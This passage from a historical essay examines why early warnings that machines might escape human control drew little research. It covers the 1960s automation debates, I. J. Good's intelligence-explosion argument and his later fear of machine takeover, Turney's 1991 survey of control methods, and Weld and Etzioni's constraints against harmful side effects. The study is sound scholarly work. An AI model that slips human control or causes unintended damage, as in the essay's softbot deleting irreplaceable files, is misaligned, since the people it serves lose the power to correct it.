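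The committee also proposed that the government use its licensing power to regulate "the speed and direction of cybernation". An official worried about control could have used a licence to examine a machine's purpose before its owner switched it on, the kind of check Wiener had wanted. But the committee's aim was "to minimize hardship" for workers.

Lee White, a presidential assistant, replied for the White House on 6 April, about two weeks later. He promised the memorandum "thoughtful consideration" and pointed out that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The committee knew about this plan and had said in its covering letter that such measures seemed bound to fall short. The commission therefore cannot be credited to the memorandum, but its signers got an official answer faster than anyone who raised the control question.

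### Bell's reply

Bell replied to the Ad Hoc Committee while serving on the new commission. He began with the saying "For example is no proof" and argued that striking cases of automation reveal little until someone measures its effect on the whole economy.

Bell used output per hour of work as his measure. It had grown by about 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and by about 3% a year since the war, which looked like a large acceleration. But the fastest growth, 5.7% a year, was in agriculture, and Bell attributed it to surplus workers leaving the farms for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, where people expected to see the effects of computers, the postwar figure was only 2.5%. According to a Department of Labor study he cited of the 36 largest industries, which accounted for almost half of civilian employment, at most 14 could use computers to control production in the coming decade,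 and eight of those were already highly mechanized.

Bell blamed unemployment on slow growth instead. If 70 million workers each produce 3% more every year, the economy has to create about 2 million jobs a year just to keep the same number of people employed, and the labour force was growing as well. He calculated that national output had to grow by 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from rising, but it had grown that fast in only three of the previous eight years.

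His most striking evidence came from the federal government, which he regarded as one of the heaviest users of automation. The Civil Service Commission had surveyed ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees and found that in three years computers had displaced 1,628 of them, about one in 800. The agencies reassigned 77% of these people at the same level. No more than 2%, about 33 people, lost their jobs.

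The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. As Bell acknowledged, the federal government was expanding rapidly and could easily find other work for its clerks, which a declining coal company could not do for its miners. A count of displaced employees also leaves out people an employer would have hired without a computer. Still, Bell showed that the crisis the committee had described as already happening was hard to find in the figures.

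Bell's standard of proof suited unemployment, because a few dramatic cases may hardly affect the national total, but it would not have suited the control question. If a military computer started a war for a reason its designers had not intended, one example would be enough, and nobody could have foreseen it from productivity statistics. Bell did not consider such cases. He said that the prospect of computers running the whole manufacturing economy with a handful of workers belonged to "the realm of science fiction", but his objection was that industry was nowhere near it.

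### The national commission

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964, and its members met for two days a month from January 1965. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Howard Bowen, the president of the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. Its fourteen members included Reuther, Bell, the economist Robert Solow and executives from Texas Instruments, Polaroid and IBM, but none worked on artificial intelligence or cybernetics.

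The law directed the commissioners to assess the pace of technological change, identify the workers it was likely to displace in the next ten years, and recommend what governments should do. They were also to consider how new technology could serve needs such as health and housing. One clause mentioned effects on "social structure, and human values", so they could have discussed control.

Like Bell, the commission found that productivity growth had risen, from 2% a year before 1947 to 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965. It saw no sharp break with the past and expected none in the coming decade. It argued that machines displaced some workers in some places, but that overall unemployment depended on the demand for goods and services. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work", the commissioners wrote. They thought events had proved them right. Johnson's tax cuts had begun early in 1964, and Bowen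 noted in his introduction that unemployment had since fallen from 5.4% to about 4%.

The commissioners nevertheless recommended that the government become the employer of last resort, beginning with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. They proposed two years of free public education after high school and a national computer system to match people with job vacancies. They also asked Congress to study a minimum income for every family, which brought them close to the Ad Hoc Committee's position, although they rejected its account of the economy.

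The commissioners would not consider slowing technology down. In the introduction, which was not part of the official report, Bowen wrote that there should be "no thought" of doing so deliberately. The commissioners agreed in the main text, calling a choice to reduce productivity growth "utterly self-defeating". They argued on the basis of living standards and wages, and did not ask whether there might be other reasons for caution.

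Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM, took part in the commission's discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made and sold them. His colleagues wanted hospitals and employment offices to use more computers, which would have been profitable for IBM, and nobody on the commission had proposed restricting them.

The main volume does not discuss machines escaping human control. Bowen listed the fears that technology had aroused: nuclear annihilation, pollution, damage to people's personalities, and unemployment, including the fear that machines would eventually do nearly all work. He did not mention that machines might do something their owners had not intended. The nearest passage is about medicine, where the commissioners expected computers to suggest diagnoses in the 1970s and assured readers that the computer would act like a consultant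 and would not replace "the judgment of the physician." They also recommended safeguards for the privacy of people in the job-matching system. The commission also published volumes of background studies, including one on computers by Paul Armer, but endorsed none of their findings.

The commission's method made the omission almost inevitable. Studies of past inventions suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. The commissioners reasoned that anything likely to matter much by 1976 must already be in commercial development, where they could identify it. Their inquiry therefore excluded a machine that nobody yet knew how to build. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the century, but that could still be decades after the period Congress had asked about.

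The commissioners came near Wiener's subject in two places. Edwin Mansfield's study of how fast new equipment spread included the high-speed bottle filler among its twelve innovations. Mansfield counted how many firms had bought the equipment, whereas Wiener had used his bottle factory as a warning. The commissioners also criticized gross national product as a guide to policy. They pointed out that if a factory pollutes a stream and then builds a filtration plant, the cost of the plant is added to national output. This resembles Wiener's worry about badly chosen purposes, but the commissioners were thinking of governments that aim at a misleading number, and they proposed better social statistics.

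Reuther had known of at least Wiener's worries about jobs for more than sixteen years. He and the other union members, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, complained that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". They asked for national economic planning of the kind some European countries practised, but they did not raise the control question either.

The most searching critic also kept to economics. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books wrote in December 1966 that Johnson had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and that it had avoided even using the term. He imagined a similar commission on horses in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had long been rising, their working hours were falling and they ate well, so the commission would have predicted steady employment. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of government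 spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The fable is a good argument against extending past trends into the future, whether the forecast is about work or about human control of machines. But the tractors in the fable do what farmers want, and the reviewer was concerned with how to divide national income between workers and the owners of machines.

### Whether jobs displaced control

Falling unemployment badly weakened the case for alarm about jobs. The Ad Hoc Committee had expected no substantial fall in unemployment among black Americans and saw a permanent jobless class forming. But in 1965 alone, the unemployment rate among people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, and the commission reported that black workers were among those who had gained most. Wiener's forecast had been no more accurate. The Korean War began ten months after his letter to Reuther, and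 unemployment was only 2.9% in 1953.

Job growth by 1966 was not a fair test of automation's long-run effects, since spending on the Vietnam War was also creating jobs, but it was enough to change the debate. The Government of Canada (1979) concluded that Michael had expected slow changes to happen quickly. In this view, it was not surprising that a "business as usual school" had "overwhelmed" him and similar "voices of doom" in the later 1960s.

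The failed predictions of mass unemployment may have made people more sceptical of everything Wiener and his admirers had said about machines. A 1964 *Fortune* article had discussed both mass unemployment and a takeover by intelligent machines, so readers who saw the first fear fade could easily have dismissed the second. But full employment is no evidence that a machine's purpose matches its owner's, and neither Bell nor the commissioners claimed it was. Samuel had rejected Wiener's argument in 1960, well before unemployment fell, for reasons to do with how programs work. If the failed job predictions discredited the warning about control, they did so by association, and too late to explain why AI researchers were already unconvinced.

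The argument that concern about jobs crowded out concern about control is strongest for Reuther. He had a powerful union and a seat on the commission, and when Wiener first wrote to him, it was only about employment. Theories of how issues compete for public attention would predict this crowding out, because an official can pursue only a few causes at once. But Reuther might not have taken up control even if Wiener had written about that instead, because unemployment directly threatened his members' wages, while a machine that misunderstood its instructions was, in 1949, a problem for its owner.

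In the press, interest in each subject seems to have increased interest in the other. The *Times* headline about "machine peril", the exchange with Samuel and the *Fortune* article all appeared between 1959 and 1964, when concern about automation was high. Editors who wanted articles about computers taking jobs had a reason to print what Wiener thought computers might do next. Participants in the debate did complain about distraction, but from social problems rather than from Wiener's warnings. Bell ended his essay by warning that "the specters of automation" could only distract people from harder political and economic problems. He wanted less talk about machines of any kind and more public spending on housing, transport, medical care and education.

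There is also no sign that the commission displaced an inquiry into controlling machines. Congress set it up because unemployment had stayed high since the Korean War. Without that problem, Congress would probably not have created the commission, and the money would not have gone to studying whether machines might pursue the wrong ends. Evidence of displacement would be something like an early draft of the law that mentioned control, or a scientist who proposed such research and was told by a funder that jobs came first. Neither appears in the commission's account of its origins or in the attacks on its report.

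The later 1960s are the clearest test, because the jobs question had lost much of its urgency by then and anyone who had put the control question aside was free to return to it. Yet in 1970 Good was still hoping that somebody would start an association.

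## I. J. Good's 1965 paper and the lack of a problem to work on

Unlike Wiener, Good had no trouble with the military. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he spent eleven years after the war at Government Communications Headquarters, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He then worked for the Admiralty and for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government. In a note that flyingpenguin reproduces, Good wrote that he had based his monograph on two talks, one given in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963. AI researchers therefore had a chance to hear about ultraintelligent machines from a well-connected colleague. If they did nothing about the danger, one possible reason is that he gave them no problem to work on.

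### The argument and its proviso

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it, so it should be able to design a better machine, which would be a better designer still. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this also requires that improvements not get harder faster than the designers get more capable. If each machine improved on its predecessor by only half as much as that predecessor had improved on the one before, the gains would never add up to twice the first one, and intelligence would level off.

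Good expected otherwise because he thought the hard part came well before human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1962 paper in which Good guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good inferred that getting from the lizard to the baby would mostly take money, and that a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better".

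He used similar reasoning in 1965 against the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. Nobody in 1965 could test this guess about how intelligence grows with expense. Good's reply appears in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat.

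Good's argument addresses control only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This is close to circular, because people who can rely on the machine for honest and complete instructions already control it in the way that matters most. Without that reliability, the instructions are worthless. The machine must therefore be docile before people ask it for instructions, and the proviso does not explain how to make it so.

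Good had been more specific in a 1959 report, which lukeprog quotes. He wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". An engineer could at least have asked how to give a machine an aim. By 1982 Good was considering whether one approach might be to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the basic questions of ethics, since philosophers had not settled them in 2,500 years.

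Most of the 1965 monograph's nearly sixty pages are about how to build the machine. Good wanted to take "more of the magic out of the brain" and started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. In 1949, Hebb had proposed that nerve cells that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections until they form an assembly, which tends to fire as a whole and can represent an idea. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, that can belong to several assemblies, so that one thought can help trigger the next. He had evaluated Rosenblatt's Perceptron for IBM in the late 1950s, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

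A reader could have found several research projects in Good's paper, on memory, meaning and information retrieval, all of which would have helped to make machines more intelligent. Good declined to speculate about the machines that would come after the first, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Good's dates and his change of mind

Good attached dates to his argument from the start. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted the intelligence explosion for 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. In the 1965 paper he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not before the end of the century, and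 in 1970 he moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

By his own estimates, the matter was urgent. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, only four years before the earliest date in his range. Yet he seems to have done little to bring this about. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers, but he also sorted computers into thirteen generations and discussed "press-button peace", a scheme for computerised international cooperation. His job was in statistics, he had been a research professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute since 1967, and the IEEE Computer Society credits him with more than 900 papers. Good was a gifted mathematician who believed that the danger was real and perhaps only decades away, yet he spent most of his working life on other questions, as we would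 expect if he could see no way to make progress on this one.

Good also changed his mind about the outcome. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he supplied a biographical note written in the third person, which Barrat later obtained from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalled his claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, and said he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition left people unable to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. The passage on machines is only a few sentences long and contains almost no argument, so it is better evidence of Good's mood than of any new discovery. It would also have given a computer scientist even less to work on than the monograph had, because laboratory research could not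 resolve competition between countries.

### Who used the paper before 2000

Good advised on the film *2001*, and the AI researcher Donald Michie, an old colleague from wartime codebreaking, drew on the paper in 1972. Otherwise the argument spread slowly. From the years 1966 to 1993, lukeprog's timeline quotes four non-fiction works by people other than Good, and two of them plainly draw on him. One is by Julius Lukasiewicz, who in 1974 repeated the line about survival but added that the machine might instead "render the human race redundant". The other is Vinge's 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*. Both writers were interested in what would happen to humanity, and neither turned the argument into a research problem for engineers.

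Researchers who wrote about controlling machines in the early 1990s did not rely on Good's work. In *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, published in a Canadian AI magazine, Turney (1991) asked how people could control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Turney, who worked on machine learning at Canada's National Research Council, considered giving the machine harmonious goals, threatening to destroy it, rewarding it and linking it to a human brain. He found a difficulty with nearly every method. Seven of his ten references are to books and stories by science fiction writers, and none is to Good.

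The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Good suggests how the profession ranked the paper. It praises his "remarkable predictions", but its example is a 1962 forecast of how fast computer circuits would run by 1978. Its list of five significant publications omits the paper on ultraintelligent machines. The paper's reputation came later. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

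### Why scientists choose soluble problems

In the 1960s, the biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". He meant that scientists get no credit for struggling with a question that is beyond them, so good ones pick the most important problem they think they can solve. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had similarly argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that in normal times scientists work largely on puzzles, which they have reason to believe are soluble and whose solutions they would recognise. He added that the most pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, may not be puzzles in this sense.

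An AI researcher in 1965 could get a doctorate by writing a program that solved algebra problems, because examiners could see whether it worked. They would probably have had no similar way to judge progress on keeping an ultraintelligent machine docile.

But Kuhn's example of cancer shows the limits of this explanation. In 1971 the US Congress passed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded research on a disease that scientists did not know how to cure. People were dying of cancer, so the government was willing to pay for the tools and basic biology that might make the problem solvable. The lack of a method can explain why individual researchers avoid a subject, but not why nobody funds the search for one. Nor does it explain why nobody started Good's association, which needed only a few interested people and somewhere to meet.

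### What researchers could have studied in 1965

No program in 1965 could have demonstrated the failure that Wiener described. Samuel's checkers program learned, but it only played checkers, and the board held nothing it could damage by winning. Other programs solved puzzles or logic problems by searching for a series of permitted steps from a starting position to a goal. Their programmers had to list every object and every effect of every step, so these programs could not cause harm that nobody had already described to them, such as flooding a cellar while fixing a pipe.

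Theoretical work did not require better machines. By 1965 mathematicians had a precise account of rational choice, in which an agent averages the values of each action's possible results, weighted by their probability, and takes the action with the highest average. Good worked in this tradition. Somebody could have asked what happens when such an agent maximises a quantity that leaves out something its owner cares about, and whether the owner's loss grows as the agent gets more options.

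Economists and management scholars asked the human version of this question within about ten years. In 1973, Stephen Ross published a mathematical theory of how to pay an agent whose interests differ from his employer's. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collected cases of organisations that got the behaviour they rewarded instead of the behaviour they wanted. Wiener's bottle factory would have fitted among them. Neither man needed a computer for this work, but both had existing employees and organisations to write about, while a theorist in 1965 would have been describing machines that did not exist.

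### Program verification

Around the same time, computer scientists developed a successful field to deal with another kind of unintended machine behaviour, the kind caused by programming mistakes. Testing can reveal these mistakes but usually cannot show that none are left. Early in the 1960s, McCarthy was already urging programmers to prove that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do.

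Robert Floyd showed one way to do this in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). He attached statements about the program's variables to points in its flowchart. If the statement before each step guarantees the statement after it, and the first statement is true when the program starts, then the last will be true if it finishes. C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), turned this into a system of logic. His basic formula, P {Q} R, means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes. For example, if x is 5 before a program adds 1 to it, x will be 6 afterward. Proving something about a loop, which repeats the same instructions, requires finding a statement that stays true after every pass.

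These methods were far from practical, because researchers wrote the proofs by hand and a proof could easily be longer than the program. The field grew anyway, and both men later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. AI researchers knew about the work too. The Chessprogramming wiki cites a 1966 paper by David Cooper on mathematical proofs about programs, which appeared in the first volume of *Machine Intelligence*, a series for AI research. Computer scientists were therefore willing to spend years on making machines do what was intended, long before they had adequate tools.

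Verification had advantages that Good's problem lacked. Programmers met bugs every day and their employers paid for them, so nobody had to believe in a future machine to see why verification mattered. Each new proof was also a definite result. But verification takes the specification as given, and researchers left aside whether the specification was what anyone wanted. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had specified maximum production, a verifier could have proved that the program met his specification, and the program would still have bankrupted him.

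### A call to arms in 1994

Some researchers came closer to Wiener's question once they had programs that could plan and act. In 1990, Steven Vere and Timothy Bickmore described Homer, a program that controlled a simulated submarine and understood some English. Turney reports that Homer would shoot a mine or a shark but not a person, in keeping with science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined what such laws might mean for information technology. Interest in control thus appeared when there were programs to control, which is roughly the timing the explanation predicts.

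The most technical of these efforts was by two computer scientists at the University of Washington. In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. They also imagined a software agent, or "softbot", that deletes irreplaceable files when told to free some disk space. As in Wiener's examples, both machines do what they are told and cause harm in doing it. Safety researchers took up a similar problem, unwanted side effects, after 2010.

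Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, even if it has to refuse an order. "Restore" is weaker: the agent may disturb something while it works but should put it back afterwards, unless its orders require otherwise. They defined the first precisely. Let W₀ describe the world at the start, Wⱼ the world after the agent's jth action, and C the protected condition. The agent's plan is safe if, for every action and every object that C covers,

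if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

The agent is thus responsible only for new damage. If a private file was already open to everyone when the agent started, the agent does not have to fix this. The definition also means that any set of such constraints is consistent, since an agent can always satisfy them all by doing nothing.

Suppose a constraint requires every file to either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the softbot considers deleting a paper to free space. Before adding this step to its plan, it checks the step's effects against the constraint and finds a violation unless the paper is on tape. It has four possible responses. It could ignore the violation if the paper were already gone at the start, but the paper exists. It could prevent the effect if deletion removed the file only under certain conditions, but deletion always removes it. It can still copy the paper to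 tape first, or drop the step and look for another way to free space. Each check takes little computing time.

The scheme works only if the agent knows everything relevant about the world and the exact effects of its actions, and if nothing else changes the world while it acts. Somebody must also think of the constraints, which was Wiener's objection to failsafe devices. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged most of these limits. They ended with a list of unsolved questions that other researchers could work on, including whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm at all.

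They could probably have stated the basic definition twenty years earlier, because logicians and AI researchers had ways of describing actions and their effects by about 1970. The efficient method for checking plans was newer and drew on work published between 1977 and 1992. They do not seem to have got the idea from the early warnings, since their 29 references include a story by Asimov and a survey of software safety but nothing by Turing, Wiener or Good. The subject did not keep them from getting official support, and they acknowledged grants from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

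Even so, Weld and Etzioni's call to arms seems to have produced little direct follow-up in the next few years. One later example is Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which applied verification to agents that learned by altering their own plans. A program rechecked each altered plan against fixed constraints. By 2009, when a book on the safety of multi-agent systems reprinted their paper, Weld and Etzioni had long since turned to other work. In 1996 they helped found Netbot, a company that built a shopping search service for the web.

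A well-defined problem, a workable method and respectable funders were therefore not enough to start a field. Weld and Etzioni had warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them safe, but few such agents existed in 1994. Anyone worried about a softbot could also simply refuse it permission to delete files, whereas programmers in 1969 could hardly avoid bugs.

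## Failed forecasts, weak programs and the AI winters

Some of the founders of AI had expected machines to match people well before 1994, but few programs that year could even act on their own. The failure of those forecasts could explain the neglect of loss-of-control warnings in several ways. People may have seen how weak the machines were and felt no danger. The failed forecasts may have made all talk of superhuman machines sound foolish, and the AI winters may have removed the money and confidence that research on control would have needed. Each explanation applies from a different date. The machines were weak from the start, but a forecast can discredit a subject only after it has visibly failed, and a funding cut cannot explain neglect that came before it.

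### The forecasts

The best-known predictions come from a dinner speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). His listeners used mathematics to solve well-defined management problems, such as scheduling a factory. Simon told them that computers would soon also handle ill-defined problems, for which managers relied on judgement and intuition. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his forecasts. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. By then, most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about them. He also said that machines able to handle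 every kind of problem people handle would come in "a visible future", but gave no date.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Some people had doubted Simon at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained to the journal within months. In *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

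In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because comparative advantage depends on what each party does relatively well. People would have one in some kind of work even if machines did every job better. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon expected machines that could replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years".

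Minsky was nearly as confident. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This was a loose deadline, since he was 33 and lived until 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. McCarthy seems to have agreed. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

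The most extreme forecast may be an invention. In a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months on its own, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable too optimistic and wanted to allow 15 years, but this claim is no more reliable than the rest of the article.

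Even setting aside the *Life* article, Simon and Minsky had predicted human-level machines within a few decades. But most early AI papers contained no forecast, and at a 1961 panel McCarthy and Minsky failed to convince John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs. McCarthy told him that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

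### What the programs could and could not do

Pierce had reason to ask. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's predictions with the programs that existed eight years later. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. A later program by Hao Wang used a more mechanical method and proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Another program found a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus traced this proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300, although the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had announced that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it.

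Progress in chess was worse. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon called their chess program "good in the opening" before they had finished debugging it. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Wiener had already picked up the exaggeration, telling a meeting of philosophers in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus blamed Newell, Shaw and Simon for such beliefs. Wiener's argument about control did not depend on chess, but a specialist who knew how badly the programs played had a reason to distrust his account of what machines could do.

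The main technical obstacle was the combinatorial explosion. To find a solution or a good move, a program listed the available moves, then the moves that could follow each one, and so on until it found a promising result. A program that looks d steps ahead, with b choices at every step, may have to examine bᵈ sequences.

| Steps ahead | 3 choices at each step | 30 choices at each step |
|---|---|---|
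| 2 | 9 | 900 |
| 5 | 243 | 24.3 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 590 trillion |

A chess player has roughly thirty choices in an ordinary position. Suppose a computer could examine a million sequences a second, far more than any machine of the 1960s. It would search every ten-step sequence in 0.06 seconds if each step had three choices, but would need almost 19 years if each had thirty. Faster hardware would not help much, because with thirty choices a computer a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further in the same time. A program could therefore work perfectly on a puzzle with few choices and be useless on a slightly more complex one.

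Researchers tried to limit the explosive growth in the number of branches a program had to search by using heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which branches to ignore. Dreyfus objected that every heuristic then available for chess either excluded some good moves or left too many branches to search. In the 1970s computer scientists showed mathematically that many of AI's standard problems belonged to a class for which nobody knew a method that always avoided such growth.

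Programs also lacked the background knowledge that people use without noticing. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how researchers at MIT avoided this problem by writing programs for "microworlds", tiny artificial settings that a program could represent completely. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1971, answered typed questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table and moved them on request. It could work out what "it" referred to in a sentence, largely because the table held so few things that the word could refer to. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration and that the program was never reliable, even with the blocks.

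A scientist could look at such programs and reasonably decide that control was a problem for somebody else. Claude Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, did so in 1963. In a survey of computing that Muehlhauser quotes, he asked what people would do if machines became smarter than they were and started to take over. He answered that, judging by "the I.Q. level of machines now in existence", people would not face that problem for a long time, if ever. He was right that it was a long way off, but he gave no reason to think that control would be easy when the time came.

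### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus argued that the disappointments had a common cause. In game playing, problem-solving and translation, researchers succeeded early with the simplest tasks and then got less and less for their effort. They still counted every new program as a step towards human intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus thought the programs left out most of what people do when they think. In a record of a chess player thinking aloud, the player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called working through moves "counting out", and computers were good at it. But the player's sense of the whole board had drawn his attention to the rook, without his examining every piece in turn. Dreyfus believed that people could also tell the essential features of a problem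 from accidental ones, and leave a word or a situation ambiguous until the context settled it. A chess program, for example, needed a fixed definition of "danger", whereas a good player's idea of danger depends on the rest of the position.

Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's paper weak but judged it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". The symbolic programs of the 1960s did not grow into general intelligence. Dreyfus was less successful in his claims about computers in general. An MIT chess program beat him in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by counting out an enormous number of possible moves. Dreyfus also concluded that machines would need an entirely different kind of hardware to recognise patterns as people do, but neural networks now do much of this on digital computers.

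AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or attacked him. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus had ventured into areas where he had "neither sensitivity nor knowledge". The two sides argued about whether machines would ever be intelligent, and neither had much interest in warnings about what would happen if they were. By 1965 Dreyfus was complaining that philosophers and moralists "credulously assume" that highly intelligent machines already exist. He thought that anyone who discussed very capable machines had probably believed too much publicity, and he wanted philosophers and moralists to ask only how far a computer could manage the simple behaviour of children and some animals.

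### The ALPAC report on machine translation

Machine translation was the first part of AI to receive an unfavorable official verdict. After the US government had funded about a decade of work on translating Russian by computer, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, with Pierce as chair. Hutchins (1996) explains in *ALPAC* that the committee considered only the needs of government agencies and scientists, and found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

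The committee concluded in its November 1966 report that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. Researchers at Georgetown University had needed people to correct their program's output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read better than the output of much newer systems. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because the builders had designed the early system for a small set of chosen sentences. But the comparison does show how misleading success on a toy problem could be. Pierce drew the same lesson and urged the government to fund research on language at a realistic scale because miniature models had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

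The committee estimated the government's spending at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer to what American translation research received. Funding had begun to fall before the report. Georgetown got no funding after 1963, while a University of Texas project lasted until 1975. The damage to the subject's reputation was more general, and Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

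Translation researchers had promised a specific product to agencies that wanted it, and those agencies could measure the result and stop paying. Nobody had made such a promise about controlling intelligent machines, so that subject had no funding to lose. But doubts about whether intelligent machines were possible could still make it less credible.

### Lighthill and the disputed winter of the 1970s

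In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. It published his survey, with several responses, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). McCarthy writes in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey was meant to help the Council decide on funding requests, but Haigh thinks the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing support from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

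Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots", and he thought the field would split. After twenty-five years of research, the best chess programs played like a good member of an English county club, and a general-purpose problem-solving program seemed "as remote as ever". The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill condemned had a clear aim of its own, which was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

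"Able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and "awe-inspiring possibilities" from machines cleverer than people by 2000. He suggested that readers "compare the predictions of the past against performance" and did not examine the scientists' reasons. This is a credibility discount, in which people give less weight to talk of superhuman machines because earlier forecasts failed. Lighthill also refused to base any decision on speculation about what might happen after the end of the century. He listed Good among the many people whose writings or comments had informed him, so he may well have come across the argument about an intelligence explosion, but he did not discuss it.

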